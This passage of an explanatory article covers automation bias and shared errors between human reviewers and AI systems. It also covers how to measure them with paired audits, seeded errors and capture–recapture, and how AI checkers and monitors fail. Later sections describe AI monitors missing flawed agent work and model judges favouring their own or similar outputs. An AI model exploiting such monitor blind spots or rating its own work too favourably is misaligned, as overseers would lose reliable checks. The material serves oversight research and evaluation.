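The heatmaps apparently halved the problem, but the heatmap round always came last, when the radiologists had already seen every case twice and had more experience of the AI. The study therefore cannot separate the heatmaps' effect from that of practice. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that the researchers do not regard the rates as estimates of how often the problem occurs in real screening.

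### Physicians advised by a language model

A randomised trial gives firmer evidence that wrong advice causes the harm. For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2026) recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan with 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or conventional sources. Half the physicians received recommendations without errors. For the other half, the researchers planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

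Assessors who did not know each physician's group scored the reasoning behind each diagnosis. After statistical adjustment, the physicians with flawed recommendations scored 14 percentage points lower. They also ranked the correct diagnosis first 18 percentage points less often. Consulting the model was optional, but about 70% of physicians in each group did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

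Those losses are averages over six cases, only three of which had a planted error. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the loss on the cases with errors was about twice as large, at 28 points for reasoning and 37 for the first-choice diagnosis. The physicians would then have named the right diagnosis in between 54% and 62% of the cases with errors, depending on whether one uses the adjusted difference or the raw averages. But the groups may not have done equally well on the error-free cases, since a physician who spots one error might start to doubt good advice too.

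The comparison group had correct advice, so the trial measures the difference between good and bad recommendations, not how the physicians would have done alone. Bad recommendations had a large effect even though every participant had received 20 hours of training. Because there was no untrained group, the trial can't show whether the training helped. ChatGPT-4o is an old model, but the researchers planted the errors, so its own accuracy matters less than how convincing the altered recommendations looked.

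### Splitting accuracy by whether the model was right

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) examined both sides of the average with a much larger sample of 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether a model was lying or whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. The raters were paid online workers, so the results are weaker evidence about professionals than those from hospitals.

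Some raters worked alone. Others saw up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's model Sonnet, with a short reason for each. A third group used Google's Gemini, which divided each question into parts and filled in its high-confidence answers. At least three people rated each question under each arrangement, and the researchers used the most common answer.

Assistance made little difference to overall accuracy, which was 62.5% without help, 61.7% with Sonnet's candidate answers and 64.5% with Gemini's method. Shi and colleagues then sorted the questions by whether the model answered them correctly on its own, much as the sequential equation separates a reader's failures.

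Raters' accuracy on the questions the model got wrong is close to a catch rate, because a rater who is right where the model is wrong could correct it. This accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with Sonnet's candidates and from 36.2% to 21.8% with Gemini's method. On questions the models got right, raters' accuracy rose by 7.3 and 11.5 points, respectively. The published percentages for Sonnet work out as follows.

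| Out of 1,000 questions | Raters right without help | Raters right with Sonnet's candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet right (653) | 498 | 546 |
| Sonnet wrong (347) | 127 | 71 |
| All | 625 | 617 |

The raters gained 48 correct answers on questions Sonnet had answered correctly and lost 56 on questions it had answered incorrectly. Even without help, the raters and Sonnet were both wrong on 22% of the questions, compared with the 13% expected if their errors had been independent. When the raters could see the candidates, both were wrong on about 28%, so the coincident-failure ratio rose from about 1.7 to 2.1.

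On one set of questions about lying, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong and another listed candidate was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Deference to Sonnet's top answer doesn't adequately explain this, because the researchers shuffled the candidates and hid how confident Sonnet was in each. The wrong answer, or the reason given for it, was probably convincing in itself.

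Corrections also fell in a task with an obvious safety purpose. Without help, raters correctly judged 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans. This fell to 81.2% with Sonnet's candidates and 84.9% with Gemini's method, while accuracy on safe plans rose.

These comparisons are observational and cannot establish that assistance caused the changes. Shi and colleagues ran the three arrangements as separate studies, have no record of assigning people to them at random, and used a different model for each kind of assistance. "Model wrong" refers to the model's standalone answer, which could differ from what a rater saw. On one set of factual questions, for example, the standalone models could search the web but the assistants could not, and raters' accuracy with Sonnet's candidates fell by 26 points.

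Older ratings also reversed the apparent effect of assistance until the researchers removed them. On some tasks, these ratings gave the unaided group more votes per question, and larger panels tend to be more accurate.

### What artificial error rates do to the figures

In all these experiments, the machine was wrong far more often than most organisations would tolerate in routine use, because a realistic error rate would give researchers too few errors to study.

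| Study | How often the machine was wrong | Right on those cases without its output | Right on those cases with its output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alberdi and colleagues, unmarked cancers only | 20 of 30 cancers, 9 of them unmarked | 46% | 21% |
| Taib and colleagues, missed cancers | 14 of 40 cancers | 71% | 39% |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of 40 suggestions | Not compared | 20% to 46%, by experience |
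| Pesapane and colleagues, advice first | 30% of recommendations | Not compared | At most 64% |
| Qazi and colleagues, first-choice diagnosis | 3 of 6 cases | Not compared | About 54% to 62%, if the other cases were unaffected |
| Shi and colleagues, Sonnet | 35% of questions | 37% | 21% |

Any overall score depends on how often the model is wrong. With Sonnet's candidates, raters gained 7.3 points where the model was right and lost 16.1 where it was wrong, so the two effects cancel when the model is right about 69% of the time. Sonnet was right 65% of the time. Shi and colleagues had chosen tasks on which a screening model scored below 70%, to leave room for people to contribute, and that choice partly explains why the average barely changed.

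If a better model were right on 95% of the questions and raters responded to it in the same way, their overall accuracy would rise from about 74% to 80%. But the number of questions that both the raters and the model got wrong would also rise, from about 32 to 40 per 1,000. Judged by overall accuracy, the assistance would look like a clear success, even though raters would miss more of the model's errors.

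Catch rates don't depend mechanically on the error rate, so they are safer to apply in other settings. They can still change with it, because people look less carefully for errors they seldom meet, so an experiment full of errors may overestimate how many a reviewer would catch at work. Alberdi and colleagues partly avoided this problem by using readers who had got used to the program when it failed less often, but half of the cases in their study were cancers, far more than in a clinic.

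Other features of the experiments have the opposite effect, lowering the measured catch rates. Planted errors are usually plausible, whereas real machines also make absurd mistakes that almost anyone would catch. Cases chosen because the machine failed on them also tend to be hard for people. Nobody's health depends on a test reading, and Alberdi and colleagues cite research in which mammographers' accuracy on a test set correlated only weakly with their accuracy in the clinic. It is hard to say which influence is strongest, so a designer should try a range of catch rates and treat the published ones as rough guides.

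A realistic test would need a very large sample. Suppose a clinic screens 10,000 women, 80 of whom have cancer, and the program fails to mark 10% of the cancers, or 8. At the 2004 study's catch rates for unmarked cancers, readers would recall about 4 of those 8 women without the program and 2 with it. Two more missed cancers would hardly change the clinic's overall accuracy, and the clinic could connect them with the program only if it had recorded which cancers the program left unmarked.

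## Measuring shared errors in a working pipeline

The invoice firm's records have a similar gap. They show the total the clerk approved, but not what the clerk would have billed without seeing the software's figure. To find out which orders both would get wrong, the firm has to collect separate totals from the clerk and the software for the same orders.

### The paired-error audit

*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) proposes an audit of this kind for hospitals that plan to let clinicians consult a language model. The audit suits any pipeline whose reviewers can do the machine's job themselves.

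1. Choose cases from the organisation's own work, and decide in advance how to establish the right answer to each.
2. Have reviewers record their full judgement on every case before they see the machine's output.
3. Run the machine on the same information, with its version fixed.
4. Score both against the right answers, and sort the cases into four cells according to who was right.
5. Repeat the exercise with reviewers who can see the machine's output.

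Amoei and colleagues illustrate the fourth step with invented results for 1,000 cases.

| | Model right | Model wrong | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 845 | 60 | 905 |
| Clinician wrong | 80 | 15 | 95 |
| All | 925 | 75 | 1,000 |

The clinicians are wrong on 9.5% of cases and the model on 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.71% of cases (9.5% × 7.5%). Both are actually wrong on 1.5% of cases, 2.1 times as many. The clinicians are wrong on 20% of the cases that the model gets wrong (15 of 75), compared with 9.5% of all cases.

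The fifth step is necessary because the table shows only how much the model could help or harm. Clinicians who ignored the model would make 95 errors, and those who accepted all its answers would make 75. They would make 15 if they followed it only when it was right and 155 if they followed it only when it was wrong. The hospital cannot tell where its clinicians would fall in that range until it watches them use the model.

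An audit can find only the errors that its reference answers reveal. If the invoice firm scored both sets of totals against its stale price list, it would mark the wrong prices as correct, so it would need to check against the contracts instead. The model must also answer without seeing the clinician's answer. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases from a randomised trial, in which a model that answered second repeated every diagnosis on the clinician's list in 48% of cases. When the model answered first, its answer covered the clinician's whole list in 3%.

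It also helps to divide the shared errors by whether the two wrong answers match. If the software reads a smudged 7 as a 1 and the clerk reads it as a 9, both are wrong, but their disagreement shows that someone should look again. Amoei and colleagues would send such disagreements to an independent second clinician.

The audit is still a proposal that its designers have not run. They know of nobody who has published the four counts for unaided clinicians and a fixed language model on a hospital's own cases.

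### Why a small audit settles little

Fifteen shared errors is a small number, and another 1,000 cases from the same hospital might easily produce 10 or 20. The 95% confidence interval for the shared-error rate is 0.9% to 2.5%. The lower end is above 0.71%, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole excess, but the ratio could plausibly be anything from about 1.3 to 3.5.

Amoei and colleagues advise hospitals to set a limit in advance, such as 1.2 times the rate of shared errors expected under independence, and to reject the model if shared errors exceed it. In the example the limit would be 0.86%, and the model fails because the whole interval lies above it. If the interval included the limit, the audit would be too small to be conclusive, and the hospital would have to judge more cases or restrict the model to fewer kinds of case. The hospital must also check that the model is accurate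 enough, and set a stricter limit for errors that could cause serious harm.

Small audits will often be inconclusive. At the example's error rates, a pair with independent errors would pass only 3% of audits of 1,000 cases, because passing requires no more than about 2 shared errors and chance alone would produce 7 on average. With 20,000 cases, the pair would pass 60% of the time. Small audits also often fail to reject bad pairs. If the true rate of shared errors were 1.5%, an audit of 1,000 cases would find a rate clearly above the limit only about half the time.

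Few organisations could therefore show that they had met a limit of 1.2. With a limit of 2, the independent pair would pass about two in five audits of 1,000 cases. A small organisation might do better to choose a limit it can test and say that it has not ruled out a moderate overlap.

### Seeded errors

Most of the effort in a paired audit goes into cases that both parties get right, 845 of the 1,000 in the example. It takes less effort to use seeded errors, which someone adds to the work on purpose to see whether the reviewer finds them.

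Estimating the coincident-failure ratio takes two sets of seeded errors, one made by the machine and one that has nothing to do with it. Suppose the invoice firm slips 100 errors into the clerk's normal queue, 50 made by its software and 50 by a trainee. If the clerk misses 60% of the software's errors and 20% of the trainee's, the ratio is again 3, with a 95% interval from about 1.6 to 5.5. A hundred seeded errors are enough here to reject independence, but too few to estimate precisely how strong the dependence is.

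The firm can collect the software's mistakes by running it on a batch of old orders whose correct totals are now known and keeping the ones it gets wrong. It should not take them from the clerk's past corrections, because those include only errors the clerk caught. Customer complaints have the opposite bias, since they concern errors the clerk missed.

A manager who invents errors may make them too easy to catch. Suppose the manager adds a zero to 50 totals and the clerk catches 45. The firm might conclude that the clerk misses 10% of errors and that 2 bad invoices in 1,000 reach customers, when the real number is 12. Easy errors make the clerk look more reliable, but they also inflate the ratio if the firm uses them as its unrelated errors. Dividing 60% by 10% gives 6 instead of 3, so the clerk and the software look more alike than they are. The firm should therefore report both miss rates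 along with the ratio.

Ghanem recommends covering every class of error that matters and calculating a separate ratio for each. He also wants matching items that contain no error, because without them a clerk who queried every invoice would get a perfect score. He advises keeping the test items secret and replacing them regularly, so that nobody can prepare for them. The firm also needs a reliable way to withdraw seeded invoices that the clerk approves, so that they don't reach customers.

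Clerks may miss many seeded errors because they don't look for them or because they look and see nothing wrong. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing AI judgement in science, includes a comparison that can help distinguish these causes. The tester puts one known error into verified material and presents the material both as ordinary work and as an explicit audit. If clerks miss 60% of the software's errors in ordinary work but 20% in an audit, they can see the errors but are not searching hard enough. If they miss 60% either way, asking them to concentrate will not help.

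### Threat images at airports

Airport security has long used seeded errors. Screeners search X-ray images of bags for guns, knives and bombs, which almost never appear. Threat image projection adds a stored image of such an item to the images of some real bags, typically 1% to 4% of them. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether it was projected. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without it. In the airport studies that reported results, screeners were searching bags themselves, not checking a machine's decisions, so the findings are more useful for measuring attention than shared errors.

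Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million projections shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. A screener's score depends partly on luck, because some projected images are harder than others. In the first years, about 100 projections per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. That is adequate for comparing groups, but for decisions about individuals, such as the retraining that EU rules require for screeners who score too low, the researchers recommend at least 0.8. Reaching that level took 159 to 324 projections, depending on the half-year. If a firm seeded errors in 2% of its invoices, a clerk would have to check 5,000 invoices to be tested 100 times.

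The airport needed more projections in later years because screeners were catching nearly all of them, so the catch rates of good and very good screeners differed little. The screeners may have become more skilled or begun to recognise the images, and Buser and colleagues could not separate the two effects. They suggest replacing the easiest images once the average catch rate approaches 90%.

The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners with higher projection scores did better in these tests, so the scores measure something useful. But screeners caught 79% of the items in 1,184 covert tests, a lower rate than for projected threats. A screener's projection score is therefore probably higher than the share of real threats they would catch.

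Unrealistic images may be part of the reason. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger asked 51 screeners to rate 600 projected images, and the screeners judged 34% of them unrealistic. In some, the threat appeared to pass through a solid object. In others, it was somewhere no terrorist would put it, as when a gun lay on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of the images with the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with the threat inside a bag.

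In a later study by the same team, *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), 83 screeners doing a simulated task found threats more easily when the images had one of these flaws, a threat lying at an odd angle to everything around it. The researchers estimate that without this flaw, the miss rate at the airport that supplied the images would rise only from 11.7% to 12.8%. Clumsy editing therefore seems to explain little of the gap between projected and real threats, though the estimate does not cover implausible hiding places, which may matter more. For the invoice firm, making seeded errors as hard to find as real ones is probably more important than making them look exactly like real ones.

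Airports also use projection to keep screeners alert, on the theory that people find a larger share of targets when targets appear more often. In a video surveillance simulation described by the trade publication FMLink in *Carnegie Mellon*, people missed about 45% of threats when two appeared in two hours, and 25% when 25 threats appeared. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, confirmed in a laboratory that professional screeners show the low-prevalence effect, missing a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

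It is less certain that seeing projected threats helps screeners find real ones. Cormier and Fobes (1996), in *Test and Evaluation Plan for Threat Image Projection*, designed trials for the FAA to test whether projection maintains vigilance among screeners at three airports who judged the alarms of an explosives-detection machine, but this document is only the plan. Later field studies have used projection to measure screeners' performance. In Buser's four-month study, the catch rate declined over a session only when screeners had many images to examine per minute. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss security research centre, describes a study that found a similar decline after ten minutes of heavy workload. Neither finding comes from comparing screeners who saw projections with screeners who did not. There is little field evidence on fading attention in general,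 and *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* counts only four studies in real workplaces.

Projection may also train people to overlook real threats. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see only projected threats may assume a bag is safe once the system reports that it projected nothing. An invoice clerk could likewise assume that a suspicious total is correct after a message that it was "not a test". The risk is greatest where real errors are rarest. If a machine errs once in 10,000 items and a manager seeds errors in 2% of them, the reviewer will see 200 seeded errors for every real one and may mostly learn to find seeded errors.

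### Estimating the errors nobody found

Seeded errors help measure a reviewer's performance, but they do not show how many real errors remain in a batch. Capture–recapture can estimate that number. Biologists developed the method to count wild animals. They catch and mark some, release them, and see how many of the next catch are already marked. Software engineers later applied it to inspections, treating each inspector's list of errors as a catch.

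Suppose two clerks separately check the same large batch of invoices. One finds 40 errors, the other finds 30, and 20 errors are on both lists. The second clerk has found half of the first clerk's errors. If that clerk finds half of all errors, then 30 is half of the total:

estimated number of errors = 40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60

Together the clerks have found 50 different errors (40 + 30 − 20) out of an estimated 60, so about 10 should remain. The estimate is rough, with a 95% interval of about 50 to 70 total errors, so anywhere from 0 to 20 could be left.

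The calculation assumes that the two clerks find errors independently. This assumption fails when some errors are harder to find than others, even if the clerks never talk to each other.

| | Errors in the batch | First clerk finds | Second clerk finds | Both find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy errors | 32 | 24 | 24 | 18 |
| Hard errors | 48 | 16 | 6 | 2 |
| All | 80 | 40 | 30 | 20 |

The clerks' lists have the same lengths and the same overlap as before, so the formula still gives 60. But 30 errors remain in the batch instead of 10. Both clerks tend to find the easy errors, and the large overlap makes it look as if they have found nearly everything. If the stale price list caused 15 more errors, neither clerk would find them, so the estimate would still be 60 and 45 errors would remain.

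Other mistakes make the estimate too high. If one clerk concentrates on prices and the other on quantities, their lists will overlap very little even if both are thorough. Failing to match two reports of the same error has the same effect. If two clerks describe the same wrong discount in different words, it can be counted as two errors. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) gives a similar example from ecology, where errors in reading an animal's DNA create "ghosts", recorded animals that nobody catches again.

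Two lists are not enough to tell whether their findings are dependent. For this reason, *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review of a field that uses capture-recapture to count patients, strongly recommends at least three sources. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* compared several versions of the method on data from real inspections. With fewer than four inspectors, no version was accurate enough, and they substantially underestimated the number of errors.

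Engineers use the estimate to decide whether to inspect a document again. *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) examines this use when two people inspect the document. The estimated number of errors is probably too low, so a low estimate is a poor reason to stop checking. A high estimate is a good reason to check again, provided the clerks searched for the same things and somebody matched their lists properly.

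A program that flags suspicious invoices can supply one of the lists, but only if the clerk works without seeing its flags. Otherwise the clerk will find what the program found, and the estimate will fall.

### Signs that reviewers have stopped checking

Audits and seeded errors take effort, so managers often rely on figures that the pipeline already records. A high agreement rate between reviewer and machine is one of the least useful. The invoice software is right 98% of the time, so a perfect clerk would agree with it on 98% of invoices, and a clerk who never looked would agree on all of them. The approval rate has the same fault, because a clerk can sign off on an invoice without checking it.

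The number of corrections is more informative if the firm knows roughly how often the software is wrong. If the software gets 20 totals in 1,000 wrong and a clerk changes 3, the clerk has caught at most 15% of the errors. The catch rate may be lower, since some of the changed totals may have been right. Ghanem also compares overrides with the machine's measured error rate, and concludes that someone who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing.

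Reviewers' confidence can also mislead. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a new display for checking the work of an AI agent, a program that carries out a task in many steps. People using the display found errors faster and felt more confident, but it had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent were confident while missing defects that produced no visible sign, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that could expose a particular fault. Confidence is useful mainly when compared with results. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, the consultant Leigh Coney suggests asking reviewers how confident they are before and after they check, and treating high confidence with low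 accuracy as evidence of complacency.

Time spent is a better signal, but it can only show that a check did not happen. If adding up an order takes at least 20 seconds and the clerk approves most invoices in 4, the clerk is not adding up most orders. A file can also stay open for 40 seconds while the clerk does something else. Even looking may not be enough, since readers in the study by Taib and colleagues looked at missed cancers almost as often with the AI tool as without it, yet recalled far fewer of them. Records of which evidence was opened have similar limits. They can show that a clerk never opened the order slip, and so cannot have compared it with the total, but a clerk who did open it may only have glanced at it.

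Later corrections come closest to a direct count of the errors that get past review. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies using AI to do AI research record what kind of human review each output received, how much AI helped with the review, and any defects that emerged afterwards. Companies would report the share of outputs with defects and how long each defect took to come to light, separated by severity. These measures only count defects that somebody notices. Customers may not report bills that are too low, so a fall in complaints may only mean that the errors have shifted from overcharging to undercharging.

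Rechecking a random sample of approved work from the original documents avoids that problem. If the firm rechecks 250 approved invoices and finds no errors, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than 12 in 1,000 are wrong. To show with the same confidence that fewer than 4 in 1,000 are wrong, it would need to recheck about 750 and find no errors.

The sample must include items that no automatic filter has flagged. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 records of agents' work a week, or one or two in every thousand, and that people read about 50 of the flagged records. Reading those 50 cannot reveal what the monitors failed to flag. The paper proposes that AI companies report the share of seeded flaws that both the monitors and the human reviewers miss, along with how long the review takes.

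### When to measure again

A measurement of shared errors applies only to the machine version, reviewers and mix of cases tested. Ghanem would repeat it whenever the model, vendor or additional training changes for either the producer or the checker. Amoei and colleagues would require a new audit after any material change of version or any safety signal, and would name who has authority to pause the tool in the meantime. They expect this to be hardest where vendors update their models often. A buyer may therefore want a contract that guarantees notice of updates and the right to test them before use.

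Two systems with similar accuracy can require very different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's.

Changes to the workflow can affect the result even if the model stays the same. The invoice firm should measure again if it cuts the time per invoice, moves the software's total to a more prominent place on the screen, or takes on a customer who writes orders by hand.

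Repeating the audit can take less work than the original did. If the firm has kept its test orders, the correct totals and the clerks' unaided answers, it can run the new software on the same orders and fill in the four cells again within a day. The old answers remain usable only while the clerks and the kinds of order stay much the same, and the firm has to keep the orders away from the software's developers. It also has to repeat the last step with real clerks, because it has no record of how they respond to the new software.

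Between updates, errors can also shift towards the kinds the reviewer tends to miss. Amoei and colleagues recommend filling in the four cells regularly from samples of current work. They would treat a rise in shared errors, or a fall in the number of clinicians' errors that the model catches, as a warning. Small samples are slow to reveal such changes. If a hospital judges 200 cases a month and 1.5% are shared errors, it expects 3 a month. If the true rate doubled, it would expect 6, but even at the old rate chance alone would produce 6 or more in about one month in twelve. After five months it would expect 30 shared errors instead of 15, a difference unlikely to be due to chance, but it would have been using the worse combination all that time.

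## Choosing a checker that makes different mistakes

If repeated audits show that too many errors get past both the software and the clerk, the invoice firm can look for a checker that fails on different invoices than the software does. The firm has six main options.

| Checker | What it can catch | What it may share with the software | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model again | Slips that vary from one run to the next | Everything the model consistently gets wrong | A second run, which is cheap |
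| Another vendor's model | Mistakes peculiar to the first model | Hard handwriting, common misconceptions, the price list and the discount rule | A licence, and tests on the firm's own orders |
| A person | Absurd totals, and orders that are odd for a particular customer | Smudged slips, the price list, and the software's answer if it is on the screen | Wages, and attention that fades |
| A deterministic tool, which applies fixed rules | Every breach of a rule it contains, such as lines that don't add up | Mistakes in the rules, and errors that break no rule | Writing and updating the rules, and dealing with false alarms |
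| A formal proof | Every departure of the program from its specification | A wrong specification or a false assumption | Skilled work, and a specification in exact terms |
| A check against outside facts | Wrong prices and quantities, and misunderstood orders | Errors in the outside record, if the software uses it too | Delay, and the effort of getting the facts |

Most of the research concerns machines checking machines, and it begins with programs that people wrote.

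### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

In N-version programming, which Eckhardt and Lee analysed, several teams write the same program and a majority vote decides the output. Its supporters hoped that keeping the teams apart would make their programs fail independently.

The best-known test of whether separately written programs fail independently dates from 1986. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, by Knight and Leveson, describes how 27 students in Virginia and California each wrote a program to decide, from radar data, whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran a million more tests and counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 outputs differed from that of a thoroughly tested reference program.

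The programs were reliable individually. Six never failed, and on average a program failed 7 tests in 10,000. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, while we would expect about 126 from their individual failure rates if they failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

The students at both universities made similar mistakes. Four of them compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds the numbers. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, remembered that the angle between them could be 0 degrees but forgot that it could be 180. About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program.

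Eckhardt and Lee's theory attributes shared mistakes to inputs that are hard for everyone. Knight and Leveson suggested another explanation, that debugging may remove the mistakes unique to one program and leave the shared ones. If so, a well-tested producer and a well-tested checker may each make few errors but share a large proportion of them.

Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped invent N-version programming, and his former students at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) rejected the result. They said the student programmers had followed a casual process, the testing was inadequate and the problem was too small. They also said their own later experiment, with six programs, had produced a different result. Before accepting those programs, they had found only one identical pair among 82 faults.

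In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA team had counted identical faults but had never tested whether the programs failed together. Two programs can fail on the same input because of different faults. Knight and Leveson also argued that UCLA's 64-page specification prescribed algorithms, which left its programmers less room to differ. After acceptance, the UCLA team found 11 more faults, including another identical pair. This fits the idea that debugging leaves common mistakes behind, though the numbers are very small.

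Some of the criticism is fair. Students wrote short programs for a single problem, and the result might not hold for professionals writing large systems. But the critics' own experiments had the same limits. A later study led by NASA, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, used 20 programs from four universities. By Knight and Leveson's account, it used a method close to UCLA's and also rejected independence. Knight and Leveson had the stronger case on the narrow question of whether separately written programs fail independently.

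In their experiment, voting in groups of three programs greatly reduced failures, from 700 in a million for the average single program to about 40 in a million. If the programs had failed independently, the groups would have failed about once in a million. An engineer who relied on independence would therefore have underestimated the failure rate about fortyfold.

That gap matters most where the target is one failure in a billion, as it is for airliners. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at such levels, because joint failures that rare would hardly ever appear in a test of practical length.

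### Forty-eight programs from coding agents

Coding agents, AI systems that write, run and correct programs, have made it cheap to write several versions of a program. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to 23 models working through five agent systems, and asked each model for one version each in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the same kind of 200-test screen.

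In a million tests, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Yet voting helped here too. The average program failed 387 tests, and the average group of three failed 131. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed.

These findings are compatible because they make different comparisons. The programs failed together more often than independent programs would, but groups still failed less often than single programs. Readers can also work out from the published totals which failures voting removed.

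Eighteen of the 48 programs appear to have failed on the same 419 tests. A group fails on all 419 if at least two of its members are among these 18. Ron and colleagues traced the main shared mistake to a question about whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be far larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

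| Average failures in a million tests | One program | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| On the 419 shared tests | 157 | 131 |
| On all other tests | 230 | Less than 1 |
| Total | 387 | 131 |

Voting removed nearly all the separate failures but only a sixth of the shared ones. A program picked at random has a 38% chance of being one of the 18, and a group of three picked at random has a 31% chance of including at least two of them.

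Much of the improvement also came from outvoting a single bad program, which failed 10,469 tests. Without it, the average would have been about 123 instead of 173. Ron and colleagues call their result the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. The result does show that voting can protect someone from picking a very bad program, but it is weaker evidence that voting protects against mistakes the agents share, and it comes from only one specification.

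When a pipeline can pause, as invoice processing can but a missile interceptor can't, it is better to compare two programs and have someone investigate each disagreement than to rely on voting. The shared mistake then escapes only if both programs are among the 18, which is true of 14% of pairs.

Writing the two programs in different languages did little to stop them from failing on the same tests. Of the 146 such pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same tests.

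*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested more kinds of variety on 224 programming problems, using 12 models, five languages and three styles of instruction. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all five came from the same model, the figure was only 24%. Asking a model for an unconventional solution made almost no difference.

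No combination beat the best model alone. The strongest pair reached 97% by voting, and the better model in that pair reached 98% by itself. These percentages will not carry over to current systems, because the researchers excluded problems that nearly every model solved or nearly every model failed, and did not test the largest models. But a buyer can easily repeat the comparison with the best single model, and should do so before paying for five models.

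Nogueira and colleagues also inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, yet most contained the same basic mistake of relying on totals, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the values were arranged. Two programs that fail on different tests may therefore contain the same mistake and could fail together on new inputs.

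### Models judging models

The invoice firm wants a checker that can tell when an answer is wrong, which is a different task from producing a second answer. The cheapest option, using the same model again, has an extra weakness here because models tend to rate their own output too highly, a bias researchers call self-preference.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) compares how well models check their own solutions, those of related models and those of other model families. Checking other families' solutions was often more useful than the alternatives, especially self-checking, because models often favoured solutions that resembled their own reasoning. Stronger models were less effective at checking their own solutions and more effective at checking those of other families.

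Choosing a checker from a different company does not guarantee different errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models that shared a company or a basic design agreed more often on wrong answers. However, a Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on more than 99% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

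Part of this agreement is probably because some wrong answers are more plausible than others, but those are the errors a checker needs to catch. In an extreme example, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%.

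Kim and colleagues also tested what happens when a model judges other models' answers by comparing them with its own. The judge approves errors it shares and rejects correct answers it would not have given. Judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, particularly those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that the bias extends beyond a model's own family. They first had to measure similarity in a way that did not simply reward accuracy, since two models that are nearly always right will nearly always agree. Their measure compares the agreement they observed with the agreement they would expect from independent models of the same accuracy:

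similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, both are right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82%. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. The full measure also accounts for the probability each model gives to each answer.

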